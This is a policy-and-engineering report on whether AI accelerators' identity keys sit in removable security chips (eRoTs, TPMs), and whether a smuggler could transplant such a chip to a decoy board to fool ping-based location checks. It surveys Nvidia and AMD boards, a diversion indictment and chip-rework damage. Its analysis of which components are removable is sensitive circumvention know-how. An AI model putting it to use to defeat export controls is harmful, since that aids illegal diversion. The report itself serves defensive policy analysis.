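# Moving a separate security chip off an AI accelerator board: what ties the identity key to the compute die

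## How an AI chip proves its identity, and why a movable key matters

AI accelerators are the processors that data centres use to train and run artificial intelligence models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the American company Nvidia designs the best known. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced accelerators to China, but smugglers have continued to get them there. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites one estimate that more than 450,000 reached China illegally in 2024 and 2025.

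An official who wants to know where an accelerator has gone needs a way to recognise it remotely. Usually, the hardware holds a secret cryptographic key and proves the key is present by performing an operation that requires it. A serial number isn't enough, because anyone can type one into a message.

In some servers, though, the key is in a small security chip separate from the compute die, the piece of silicon that does the AI calculations. The security chip is soldered to the same board as the die or plugged into it. A technician can remove even a soldered chip, so someone might be able to move it to a decoy board, which would answer identity checks in place of the accelerator, and send the accelerator somewhere else.

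### Keys, certificates and challenges

A private key is a very large secret number. It has a partner, the public key, which anyone may know. A chip that holds the private key can compute a signature over any message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature but cannot produce one. In symbols, the chip computes

s = Sign(private key, m)

and the other side computes Verify(public key, m, s). The result is "valid" only if the matching private key produced s and nobody has altered the message m since.

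A public key alone does not show which product it belongs to. The manufacturer links it to a particular model and serial number by signing a short document called a certificate. Anyone who trusts the manufacturer's own public key can use that key to check the signature.

The verifier (the remote party checking the chip's identity) sends the chip a random number, called the challenge. The chip signs the number and returns the signature with its certificate. The verifier checks the certificate first, to learn whose key this is supposed to be, and then the signature. The number has to be new each time, because otherwise someone could record one valid response and replay it in later checks.

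A valid answer shows that something able to use the private key received this challenge and signed it. The certificate shows that the manufacturer once associated the key with a certain product. Whoever checks the answer is assuming that the key is *still* in that product, which is usually safe because most people have no reason to take their servers apart.

### Measured boot and the root of trust

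Verifiers often want to know which firmware a device is running as well as its identity, because altered firmware could misreport everything else. Firmware is the low-level software that starts and controls the hardware. The standard technique is measured boot, in which each piece of start-up code computes a hash of the next piece before that piece runs and adds the hash to a running record. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the code changes.

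The best-known home for such a record is the Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, a standardised security component in most modern PCs and many servers. A TPM accumulates the hashes in platform configuration registers (PCRs). Software cannot write a value of its choice into a PCR. It can only ask the TPM to "extend" the register:

new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the next piece of code)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. Since each value depends on all the values before it, malicious code that starts late in the sequence cannot erase the record of how it was loaded. Only a reset returns these registers to their starting value.

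The security component signs the contents of the record along with the verifier's challenge to produce an attestation, which is a signed statement by a device about its identity and the firmware it runs. The first code to run has no earlier code to check it, and some key must sign without anything on the device to certify it. Engineers call the component that holds this code and key the root of trust, because everything else relies on it.

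### On the die or beside it

An internal root of trust (iRoT) sits inside the package of the processor it authenticates. If the key is in the compute die itself, anyone who moves the key also moves the compute, which is what a tracking scheme needs.

The alternative is an external root of trust (eRoT), a root of trust in its own package on the board. An eRoT is useful because it can check the processor's firmware before the processor starts, and because a company can harden one design and reuse it on many boards. Nvidia puts eRoTs on some of its accelerator boards. A discrete TPM also sits in its own package, as does a secure element, a small tamper-resistant chip that holds a key and signs challenges with it. In each case, the key is joined to the compute by solder joints or a connector, some wires, and whatever the two chips check about each other over those wires.

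Concerns about these schemes have mostly been about theft of the key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel point out that current location checks depend on keys stored on the chip, which an adversary with physical access might extract. They propose identifying a GPU by the quirks of its hardware instead, and report up to 100% re-identification in small-scale tests.

In this report, a transplant means moving a working key-holding chip from its original board to another. It is cruder than extracting the key, in that the attacker never has to read it. The key stays locked inside the chip, so shielding that stops people from reading it does nothing to prevent the move. A transplant is also less powerful than extraction, because a copied key can be used in many places at once, while a transplanted chip can be in only one. But a transplant is enough for someone who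 only wants a single registered accelerator to appear to be at a single address.

### What a ping measures

A signature shows that a key is present somewhere, and a verifier can narrow down where by timing the response. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald describes how this would work for a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, the chip returns its authenticated identity, and the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server.

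Suppose the signed answer arrives 10 milliseconds after the challenge left. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 km in a second, and the signal had to go out and back:

distance ≤ 300,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

Light travels through optical fibre at roughly two thirds of that speed, so the limit falls to about 1,000 km if the whole route was fibre. A cautious verifier would still use the larger figure, because radio links come close to the full speed of light. If the landmark server is in Kuala Lumpur, even the larger figure rules out Hong Kong, which is about 2,500 km away.

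Errors can only make the chip look further away than it is, because congestion, detours and the time the chip spends on the signature all lengthen the delay. An owner can add delay on purpose but cannot remove any. This makes the method harder to fool than satellite positioning, where the owner could feed the receiver a false signal, but it is also less precise. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, citing researchers at Georgetown University. Slow signing reduces the precision further. If a security chip needed 100 milliseconds to sign, and the verifier could not safely subtract that time, the verifier could establish only that the chip was within 15,000 km, which would exclude very little of the planet.

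The speed of light limits how far away whatever holds the signing key can be. If the key is in the compute die, the verifier has located the accelerator, but if it is in a separate chip, the verifier has located only that chip and needs some other reason to believe that the accelerator is next to it.

### Washington's plans for location checks

This matters in practice because, as of early December 2026, the US Congress is close to requiring such checks, or something like them, by law. The Chip Security Act would oblige the Commerce Department to require exported AI chips to carry some means of detecting diversion. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July on the move to fold three China-focused export measures into the annual defence bill. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker who had to agree to the plan, approved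 it on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The final text was still not public on 4 December, so the details could change.

The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 defines a "chip security mechanism" broadly enough to include software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Rehman, who disclaims any legal training, counts about four options from which the Commerce Department would choose, including periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination and ping-based location checks. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three: inspections of facilities, company attestations, and pings. (A company attestation is a firm's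 own declaration about where its chips are, not a cryptographic attestation.) The department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, using techniques that are feasible on the day the law takes effect. The feasibility condition favours the keys that today's boards already have, wherever they are on the board.

Whether pings are feasible has been disputed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America, Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says people at Nvidia told him in private that of course they could do it, but put nothing in writing. Nvidia's later conduct fits Foster's account better than the association's. On 30 November the company said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, the younger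 firms that rent out GPU capacity, to run its Fleet Intelligence software to verify the identity and location of their GPUs. The tool already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. It judges location partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

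The case for pings over the alternatives comes largely from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, judges each method by four criteria: verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Feldgoise told Tavenner in October that the team had looked at physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory software and geolocation, which includes satellite positioning, network mapping and pings. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. Every other method fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy.

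The choice between the two remaining methods, physical inspections and pings, depends on cost. The team simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. CSET therefore recommends a central ping system, with inspectors following up on leads, though it would first let companies use any method that qualifies. It also warns that location checks have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

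A movable key should be counted among these shortcomings. Satellite positioning fails CSET's security test and pings pass it, but pings pass only if the key stays with the compute. If an owner can separate the two cheaply, a ping is no more secure than an inventory program that relies on the owner's own reports.

### Servers that were only boxes

A criminal case in New York suggests that some people have already gone to a good deal of trouble to divert AI hardware. According to the Department of Justice's March 2026 press release, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, three men conspired to send American-made AI servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia that posed as the final customer. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks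 of April and May 2025.

The three are a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, a manager in its Taiwan office, and an outside broker. Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) says the company is not a defendant. The charges are allegations, and the men are presumed innocent.

Prosecutors say that when the manufacturer's compliance staff wanted to see the servers, which were already gone, the defendants staged thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas, where the real ones were supposed to be. Some of the dummies stood in a rented warehouse for the manufacturer's audit in August 2025, and the alleged conspirators later reused some of them for a Commerce Department inspection. Before that inspection, surveillance cameras recorded the broker and an associate using a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers, which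 they then put on the replicas and their boxes. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, dates the inspection to December 2025 and also mentions a "friendly" auditor and false leases for data-centre space.

A replica of this sort can pass a visual inspection, but it could not have signed a cryptographic challenge. An inspector who had plugged in a laptop and requested an attestation would have found this out in about a minute, which is a real argument for cryptographic checks. The defendants allegedly moved the sticker that inspectors were going to check from the real machine to the false one. If inspectors check a key instead, and the key is in a chip that comes off the board, someone could move the chip to a decoy in the same way, though removing a chip takes better tools than removing a sticker.

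Remote inspection is even weaker. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that video walkthroughs are easier to stage than in-person visits, since an owner could now generate the footage with AI.

### What the owner has, and what the owner wants

The adversary is the accelerator's owner, or someone working with the owner. They have the boards, which were lawfully bought and registered to an approved address, and can open them without anyone noticing. Inspections may be months apart. The adversary also has a workshop, people who know how to repair electronics, and enough money to ruin a few boards while they practise. The owner runs the network at the approved site.

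We assume here that the owner cannot read the private key out of the security chip, cannot forge the manufacturer's signature, and has no accomplice at the factory. An owner without any one of these limits might not need to transplant the chip.

The aim is to keep the registered identity responding from the approved location while the compute die is used somewhere else. For this to work, the security chip must survive the move to a decoy board and give acceptable responses there, which depends on what its signature covers. The compute die must also run with a substitute security chip or none at all. If the accelerator won't start under those conditions, the owner has a convincing decoy in Malaysia but an unusable accelerator in China.

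Each transplant hides one registered identity, so a smuggling scheme with thousands of dummy servers would need thousands of working keys. A method that succeeds half the time on a workbench might be good enough for a researcher but too expensive for a smuggler. An imperfect defence can therefore still be useful if it makes each transplant slow or likely to destroy the chip.

Nobody appears to have published an attempt to transplant a security chip from an accelerator board. The available evidence is indirect and comes from manufacturers' documents about their boards, published attacks on TPMs in PCs and servers, and experience with moving chips in other electronics. An attack on a laptop's TPM can show that a standard permits that attack, but it may not work on an accelerator board, which has different wiring and firmware.

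## Which security chips accelerator boards carry and what their keys sign

An AI server with eight GPUs can hold a dozen or more signing keys. Some identify a GPU, but others belong to the management electronics or the main processor's start-up firmware. Someone who moves a security chip to a decoy board transfers only the identity that the chip's key represents, which may not be a GPU's.

Nvidia's arrangement has changed from one GPU generation to the next. The relevant generations are Ampere (launched in 2020), Hopper (2022) and Blackwell (2024).

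### Ampere cards with and without the extra chip

The A100 was Nvidia's leading data-centre GPU of the Ampere generation. Nvidia (2022) describes two roots of trust in its product brief for the 80 GB card that fits a standard PCI Express (PCIe) slot. The primary one is inside the GPU chip. It provides secure boot, so the GPU runs only firmware with a valid signature, and it prevents anyone from going back to older firmware with known flaws.

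Only some of the cards have the secondary root of trust, a Microchip microcontroller called the CEC1712, which Nvidia's documents often shorten to "CEC". It adds key revocation and out-of-band firmware updates, which travel over the management wiring and bypass the server's main processor. It also adds firmware attestation, a signed report on the card's firmware. The brief lists attestation as unavailable from the GPU's own root of trust, so on these cards the signature comes from the separate chip.

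Moving the security chip to another board would therefore transfer more of the card's identity on Ampere than on any other Nvidia generation. A verifier that relied on firmware attestation to recognise an A100 card would be recognising the card's security chip, the CEC1712.

Nvidia has also sold these cards without the chip. In an undated notice to customers, *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC*, Nvidia said it faced a severe shortage of CEC1712s and would offer six products with or without the chip: the A100 80GB PCIe, A40, A30, A16, A10 and A2. The change probably came around March 2022, when Nvidia revised the A100 brief to describe the two variants. Customers can tell the variants apart by the part number on the back of the card. Nvidia expected the root of trust inside the GPU to be enough for most customers, and advised only those with special regulatory requirements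 or higher security standards to look into what they would lose without the chip.

The GPU can evidently work without a CEC1712 if Nvidia builds the card that way, but this doesn't show that a card built with the chip will still work after someone removes it. On those cards, according to Nvidia, the CEC1712 authenticates the contents of the GPU's firmware memory before it permits the GPU to boot. If an owner shipped the GPU to one country and left its security chip in another, the GPU might therefore not boot.

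Whether one variant can be converted into the other depends on what Nvidia changed to make the second, which neither document explains. If the difference is a few components on the circuit board, a skilled technician could perhaps do it, but if it is a setting inside the GPU that Nvidia fixes at the factory, conversion might be impossible. The notice is therefore weaker evidence than it seems about the accelerator's half of a transplant.

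The A100 cards without a CEC1712 complicate tracking because they are genuine Nvidia products but can't provide firmware attestation. A verifier that required attestation from every A100 card would reject these legitimate cards. If it exempted them, it would need sales records to identify which cards qualified. Otherwise, an owner could claim the exemption for any card that had gone missing.

### Two roots of trust on a Hopper board

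In its brief for the PCIe version of the H100, the best-known Hopper GPU, Nvidia (2022) lists "Secure Boot (CEC)" as a supported feature and specifies a minimum CEC firmware version, so the card still had the external chip. The GPU's internal root of trust had changed much more.

Every H100 and Blackwell GPU contains a dedicated Foundation Security Processor (FSP). The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes it as the GPU's internal root of trust. The FSP starts from code Nvidia built permanently into the chip, and it must finish its own secure boot before the server's software can use the GPU. On Ampere, the driver (the server software that controls the GPU) had to coordinate several stages of checks on different small processors. On Hopper and Blackwell, the driver waits for the FSP, then sends it a single message containing the next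 piece of firmware's location and signature. The FSP starts that firmware if the signature is valid.

Someone asked on Nvidia's developer forum why the board keeps an external chip as well, in a thread titled *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?* The answers are anonymous, so they deserve less weight than a product document, but they are detailed and agree with the kernel documentation about the FSP. According to them, the external chip controls updates to the flash, the memory chip on the board that stores the GPU's firmware, so Nvidia's designers thought it made sense for the external chip to read and authenticate the contents too.

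A Hopper board starts up in roughly the following order. The eRoT, if the board has one, comes up first and authenticates the FSP's firmware. The FSP's built-in code then checks the same firmware again. Next, the FSP starts the GSP, another processor on the die, and the chain continues from there. The forum answer includes the words "if present", which suggests that some Hopper boards have no eRoT.

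A board like this can produce two different signed statements:

- The eRoT signs a statement about itself and the contents of the flash. It sends this out-of-band, using SPDM, a standard protocol by which hardware components authenticate each other and report measurements.
- The GPU signs a report about its own state. Firmware running on the GSP, inside the GPU, assembles the report and signs it.

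Each H100 signs the second statement with the private key of its own key pair, and the public key has a certificate. Nvidia introduced the key pair for confidential computing, a mode that protects customers' data even from the company that operates the server. These customers need to know that a real H100 is receiving their data. The key is also useful to an export official, who needs to know that a chip is a real H100.

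If someone moved the eRoT from an H100 board to a decoy, the decoy could sign statements about flash contents but not the GPU's report, because the key that signs the report would still be in the GPU. The verifier would detect the move only if it requested the GPU's report. If it accepted any valid Nvidia signature from the registered address, it would accept the eRoT's. The owner would also have to get the H100 running again without the chip that had controlled its firmware memory.

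Blackwell keeps the GPU's key on the die. *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* states that Nvidia fuses a private signing key into each GPU during manufacture, writing it permanently into the silicon. The key never reaches software, firmware or the host system, and Nvidia calls it the foundation of the attestation chain.

### The keys in a complete server

Most large customers buy accelerators inside servers, which have security chips of their own. Nvidia's DGX H100 is a server with eight H100s on a removable GPU tray and two CPUs on a separate motherboard tray. *Version 1.0.0*, which documents the server's first firmware release, lists three eRoTs and a TPM. One eRoT is for the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that lets administrators control the server remotely. Another is for the system BIOS, the CPUs' start-up firmware, and the third is for the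 GPU tray.

The list doesn't show how many eRoT chips the GPU tray contains or whether each GPU has its own, since one firmware version could serve several identical chips. Version numbers are weak evidence of the type of chip, but the GPU tray and the H100 PCIe card may well use the same family of firmware. The tray's eRoT firmware is version 02.0134, and Nvidia asks for CEC firmware 2.0025 or later on the card, while both eRoTs on the motherboard side have version 04.0015.

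The TPM's location is much easier to establish. It is a module on the motherboard, in a different tray from the GPUs, and Nvidia publishes a service guide, *Trusted Platform Module Replacement*, for customers who need to change one. The older DGX A100 also has a replaceable TPM on its motherboard, according to Nvidia's guide for that model. Moving either TPM to another machine would not require soldering.

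A TPM can also be on the same board as the GPUs and still be just as easy to remove, so the distance between a key and a compute die is a poor guide to how firmly the key is tied to the die. Lenovo sells a server built on Nvidia's GB200-NVL4 board, which combines Grace processors with Blackwell GPUs. Lenovo's *Install the TPM module* shows the TPM as a small card that plugs into a connector on that board, where a thumbscrew holds it down.

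A server's TPM is also limited as a way to track GPUs because one TPM can sit alongside several of them. The DGX H100 has eight GPUs and a single TPM entry in its firmware list. In *Appendix B* of a deployment guide, Nvidia specifies TPM 2.0 for a GB300 compute tray, which has four of the newer Blackwell Ultra GPUs. If an owner removed one of the four, the TPM's key would stay where it was, so the verifier would need evidence from the GPUs themselves that all four were still there.

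### What the chips in a GB200 switch tray sign

The fullest public account of Nvidia's eRoTs covers the switch trays in its GB200 NVL racks. These trays contain no GPUs themselves but carry the traffic between GPUs in different compute trays. Each has two NVSwitch chips and a small server that runs the tray's operating system, NVOS.

Nvidia's attestation guide lists every key holder in the tray. The tray has five eRoTs: one for the BMC, one for an FPGA (a chip whose circuits the manufacturer can reconfigure), one for the processor's start-up firmware, and one for each NVSwitch. The computer also has a TPM, which Nvidia describes as discrete.

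Each eRoT looks after two flash memories that hold firmware for its component, and attests to the contents of both. It also has two internal regions of flash for its own firmware, which it includes in the report. As Nvidia puts it elsewhere in the guide, each eRoT provides measurements for both itself and the component it protects. In simplified form, what it signs is

s = Sign(eRoT's private key, challenge ‖ H(eRoT's firmware) ‖ H(component's firmware))

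where H is the hash function SHA-384. The two hashes show which firmware is present. They do not show which individual component the firmware belongs to, because every board with the same release gives the same values. Nvidia's own reference data illustrate this: it publishes one set of expected values for both NVSwitches, on the grounds that they normally run the same firmware.

The key is the only part of the signed answer that identifies an individual unit, and it belongs to the eRoT. Nvidia gives each eRoT a certificate that leads back to Nvidia's root certificate. Nvidia (2026) says these certificates follow DICE, a standard way to derive a device's keys, in this case the eRoT's, from a secret in its silicon and a hash of its firmware. The certificate therefore shows that the chip is a genuine Nvidia eRoT with particular firmware, and the signature shows that this eRoT reported certain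 hashes for the neighbouring chip.

The TPM covers a different part of the start-up process. It signs PCR values that record the NVOS bootloaders and some of the start-up firmware's settings. An earlier version of the guide lists the registers as PCR 0 and PCR 7, which cover the core firmware, drivers and security configuration. The signed values contain no information about any GPU in the rack.

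The verifier never communicates directly with an eRoT. It sends its request to the BMC, which collects the signed measurements inside the tray and then makes them available. For TPM measurements, the verifier goes through the tray's operating system. The owner administers this equipment, so a remote verifier receives only its output and can't independently inspect the wires between an eRoT and its component. The signature stops the BMC from altering an answer, but it doesn't show which tray the eRoT is in or where in the tray it is.

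This arrangement is also unsuitable for the timing checks described earlier. When the BMC receives a request, it creates a task, and the verifier checks back until the task is complete. Nvidia doesn't say how long this typically takes, but with a delay of even one second, a timing check could not rule out any place on Earth. A ping-based scheme would need a faster path to whichever key it used.

### AMD's boards

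AMD's Instinct accelerators appear to have gone through a similar development to Nvidia's, though the evidence is thinner. In firmware notes for the MI300X, AMD (2026) lists a component called "ROT" with its own version numbers, separate from the firmware of the management controller and the FPGAs. This shows that there is a root of trust with its own firmware, but not whether it is in a separate package or what it signs.

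The notes for the newer MI355X give a little more detail because they describe a bug in which "EROT certificates" sometimes showed as not valid when queried (AMD, 2025). On some platforms, the default system date was earlier than the certificates' validity period, and correcting the date fixed the problem. A component with certificates almost certainly has a private key, and the E presumably stands for "external", as it does at Nvidia.

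AMD filed that bug under "SMC", its name for the management controller on the board that holds the eight GPUs. The hardware site ServeTheHome took apart several MI300X and MI325X servers and found that the SMC is a small card, held by a few screws, that slides out (*This is the AMD SMC for its Instinct UBB*). If the eRoT were on that card, AMD's external key would be removable with it. But the eRoT might equally be elsewhere on the board, and AMD may have filed the bug under SMC only because the SMC reads the certificates.

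In a white paper on the MI455X's architecture, AMD advertises that this 2026 accelerator has a silicon root of trust on the GPU itself and supports SPDM. This is close to what Nvidia did with Hopper. The white paper doesn't specify whether each GPU has a unique key, although SPDM's authentication would be of limited use without one.

This may not apply to Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips or Huawei's Ascend accelerators, whose makers design their own systems. Ascend is also a Chinese product, so the US would have little reason to track it through export checks.

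### Which keys identify a GPU

The table lists the Nvidia and AMD components. Where a manufacturer says a chip is on the board but doesn't mention a connector, the chip is probably soldered, and the table marks this as an inference.

| Product | Component | Where the key sits | What the key signs | Soldered or plugged in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere PCIe cards | Root of trust in the GPU | GPU die | No firmware attestation | Part of the GPU |
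| Ampere PCIe cards (some) | CEC1712 | Separate chip on the card | GPU firmware | Probably soldered |
| H100 PCIe card | CEC (eRoT) | Separate chip on the card | Its own firmware and the flash contents | Probably soldered |
| H100 | GPU's own key | GPU die | The GPU's report on itself | Part of the GPU |
| DGX H100 | eRoTs for BMC, system BIOS and GPU tray | Separate chips | Probably the firmware of each part | Unclear |
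| DGX H100 | TPM | Module on the motherboard | Record of the server's start-up | Plugged in |
| GB200 NVL switch tray | Five eRoTs | Separate chips | Firmware of BMC, FPGA, processor and two NVSwitches | Unclear |
| GB200 NVL switch tray | TPM | Separate chip | NVOS bootloaders and firmware settings | Unclear |
| Lenovo server with GB200-NVL4 | TPM | Small card on the GPU board | Record of the server's start-up | Plugged in |
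| Blackwell | Fused GPU key | GPU die | Basis of the GPU's attestation | Part of the GPU |
| AMD MI355X | "EROT" | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| AMD MI455X | Silicon root of trust | GPU | Unclear | Part of the GPU |

Only the keys inside a GPU identify that GPU. An eRoT's key identifies the eRoT, which reports on the firmware next to it. A TPM's key identifies the TPM, but people treat it as the server's identity because a TPM normally stays with its server.

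Even if Nvidia kept a factory record of which eRoT it mounted beside which GPU, the record would not reveal a later transplant. A verifier could use the eRoT's certificate to look up the GPU's serial number, but would find the same number after someone moved the eRoT, because the record, like the certificate, would describe the board only as it left the factory.

Identity seems to be moving onto the die. On Ampere cards, only the external chip could attest to firmware, while each Hopper and Blackwell GPU has its own key. Nvidia's switches may be making the same change. On the GB200 switch tray, an eRoT attests on behalf of each NVSwitch. For the next generation, Nvidia's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists the NVLink6 switch chip itself, alongside the eRoT, among the devices that support SPDM. That suggests the new switch can attest for itself,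 but it isn't conclusive, because Nvidia's introduction to the same scheme allows the root of trust to be either inside or outside the device.

External chips are still used, however. Nvidia's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* lists two roots of trust for BlueField, the company's line of network processors. An internal one holds measurements of the main processor cores and network hardware, and an external root of trust (eRoT) serves the management controller. A verifier therefore has to choose which one to query.

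The choice of key determines how much a transplant would achieve. If a scheme requires the key inside a Hopper or Blackwell GPU, moving an eRoT poses little threat to it. Designers might still prefer a separate chip because an eRoT can respond over the management network without involving the server's main processor, and a TPM is a standard part that works in much the same way across manufacturers. A scheme that used a separate chip, or that also had to cover Ampere cards, would rely on a key in a chip that a technician could remove.

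### Monitoring devices added from outside

Some researchers want to put new security devices next to accelerators. Baker, Kulp and colleagues set out the options in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND. They ask how rival states could check each other's compliance with rules on large-scale AI, a more ambitious aim than finding a smuggled GPU. They draw on existing literature and 18 interviews with experts.

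One option is to use the security features already inside AI chips. This would give the clearest view of what the chips are doing, but a state would have to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, and chips with weak security might need replacing. The alternative is to leave the accelerators as they are and attach devices that both sides have inspected. Such devices could be fitted to existing hardware, and their designers could focus entirely on security.

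The paper describes two kinds of devices. A network tap intercepts the data that accelerators exchange, so that inspectors can compare it with what the owner says the machines are doing. Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as power use. Alongside the sensors, a small set of physically secured chips would rerun samples of the declared work to see whether the results match. Inspectors would then check whether the declared work adds up to the total implied by the sensor readings.

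Any such device would need a key to sign its reports, and that key would again be outside the compute die. The tap and the sensors have an advantage over a TPM or a simple secure element because they report on the accelerator's behaviour. A secure element that only signs challenges would give the same response whether the accelerator beside it was training a model, switched off or absent. If an owner moved a network tap to a decoy, the tap would have no real traffic to report. A power sensor alone is easier to fool, since an electric heater also draws power, so its readings must be compared with the declared work.

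But the owner might also leave the tap in place and bypass it, because an accelerator can exchange data through an ordinary cable unless something forces it to use the tap. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest versions of the tap would require redesigned hardware next to the chip, which makes retrofitting less appealing. They also say that engineers still have to develop tamper-proof server enclosures, and they expect both on-chip and off-chip approaches to remain possible to circumvent until there is substantial progress on problems like these.

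## Removing and remounting the chip: packages, heat, yield and damage

Solder or a connector holds a security chip on its board, but neither is there for security. Solder keeps the chip in electrical contact and stops it from shaking loose, and factories can melt the solder again to replace a faulty part.

There is no published account of transplanting a security chip from an accelerator board, so any estimate of the difficulty has to come from related work. Police laboratories move chips between phones, repair shops do similar work commercially, and engineers study how solder joints fail. Their results suggest that a competent workshop could transplant the chip, though it would destroy some chips in the process.

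### Small packages and large ones

A TPM on a plug-in module, such as the one in Nvidia's DGX H100, is the easiest to move because it comes off without heat.

A TPM soldered to the board usually comes in a leadless package, a flat square about 5 mm across with no metal legs. Its contacts, typically 32, run around the edge of the underside. A technician can inspect most of the joints from the side under a microscope.

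Root-of-trust controllers often come in a ball grid array (BGA), a package whose contacts are solder balls across the underside. One example is Microchip's CEC1736, a newer relative of the CEC1712 on Nvidia's Ampere cards. Microchip's *New Real-Time Platform Root of Trust Provides an Entire Chain of Trust* (2022) announced it in an 84-ball package. Microchip's data sheet, *CEC173X-TFLX Real Time Platform Root of Trust Controller* (2024), lists that package as 7 × 7 mm and 0.8 mm thick, along with a 64-ball version that is 5.5 mm square. Most of the balls are hidden once the chip is on the board. They all have to melt before the chip will come off cleanly, and almost all of them have to make good contact again on the new board.

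The die of an H100 GPU covers 814 mm², about 17 times the area of the CEC1736's whole package, and the H100's own package is larger still because it also contains stacks of memory. Large packages are harder to rework because they warp. The materials in a package expand by different amounts when heated, which bends the package, and a wide one can bend enough to lift some of the solder balls off their contacts. A package 7 mm across bends much less.

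These sizes help the smuggler, because a transplant moves only the small security chip and leaves the GPU on its original board.

### What heat can damage

BGA rework means removing and refitting a chip whose solder balls lie underneath it. A technician heats the joints until the solder melts, lifts the chip, cleans off the old solder, attaches new solder balls to the chip and melts them onto the next board. Electronics manufacturers routinely use rework to replace faulty components. They can usually throw the old component away, but the owner in a transplant needs the old chip to survive, and probably the old board too.

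Too little heat can be as harmful as too much. If some of the solder is still solid when the chip is lifted, it can tear off pads, the small copper areas to which the solder balls are attached. *Chip-off Success Rate Analysis Comparing Temperature and Chip Type* (Ence, Runs Through and Cantrell, 2019) describes this as one way forensic examiners ruin memory chips. A smuggler risks losing the identity key if a pad tears off the chip, or an accelerator worth tens of thousands of dollars if a pad tears off the board.

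Too much heat can damage the silicon, the package or the board. Moisture makes this worse, because plastic packages absorb water from the air and can crack if it turns to steam inside them. Heckmann (2018), in *Reverse Engineering Secure Systems Using Physical Attacks*, calls this the popcorn effect and warns that it can destroy processors, memory and security chips. Heckmann wrote this doctoral thesis while working with the forensic institute of the French Gendarmerie.

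The heat also spreads to nearby components. *Developing a Repeatable and Reliable Rework Process for Lead-Free Fine-Pitch BGAs* reports that a semi-automated rework machine meant to heat a single chip partly melted the joints of the components next to it. On an accelerator board, the nearby components are expensive. The board is also much thicker than a phone's and contains more copper, which carries heat away from the joints, so the job is probably somewhat harder than experience with phones suggests.

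Heckmann found cracks inside experimental joints only after cutting and polishing them for an electron microscope. X-rays can show stray solder and bad contacts without destroying anything, but he considers an image from directly above insufficient and takes a second one at an angle. A decoy with a cracked joint might answer its first hundred challenges and then stop responding.

### Does the key survive?

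Heat can also alter what a chip has stored. Flash memory holds data as electric charge trapped in tiny cells, and the charge leaks away slowly at room temperature and very quickly when the chip is hot. Fukami, Ghose and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the reliability of chip-off forensic analysis of NAND flash memory devices*, express the effect with Arrhenius' law:

equivalent time = heating time × exp[(Eₐ/k) × (1/T_normal − 1/T_hot)]

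Here Eₐ is an energy that reflects how strongly the leakage depends on temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant, and the temperatures are measured from absolute zero. Because the temperatures are in an exponent, brief heating can cause as much leakage as very long storage. By this formula, a standard chip removal is equivalent to 833 years of storage at room temperature.

The researchers then tested this on two new memory chips from different manufacturers. They wore out some blocks of memory more than others, filled them with random-looking data, heated the chips as though removing them, and counted the wrong bits. In blocks written and erased 1,000 times, heating immediately after writing raised the error rate 17-fold in one chip and 432-fold in the other. (The paper's introduction gives the maximum increase as 259-fold, which doesn't match the 432-fold figure.) Re-reading the cells at adjusted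 voltages removed up to 94.6% of the errors and recovered all the data unless the chip had been heavily used.

This finding is a poor guide to how well a security chip keeps its key, because Fukami and colleagues tested dense memory that stores two bits in every cell. Microchip's controller has just 2 or 4 megabytes of internal flash, for its firmware, certificate chains and some other data. The TFLX version comes with firmware loaded before the customer solders the chip, so the flash contents must be able to survive soldering at least once.

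The CEC1736 can also protect its keys with a physically unclonable function, a circuit that derives a secret from tiny random differences in the silicon. These differences remain when the chip is moved, and they can't leak away as a stored charge could. If heat corrupted the firmware, the chip's permanent start-up code would reject it and enter a recovery mode, so the damage might be repairable.

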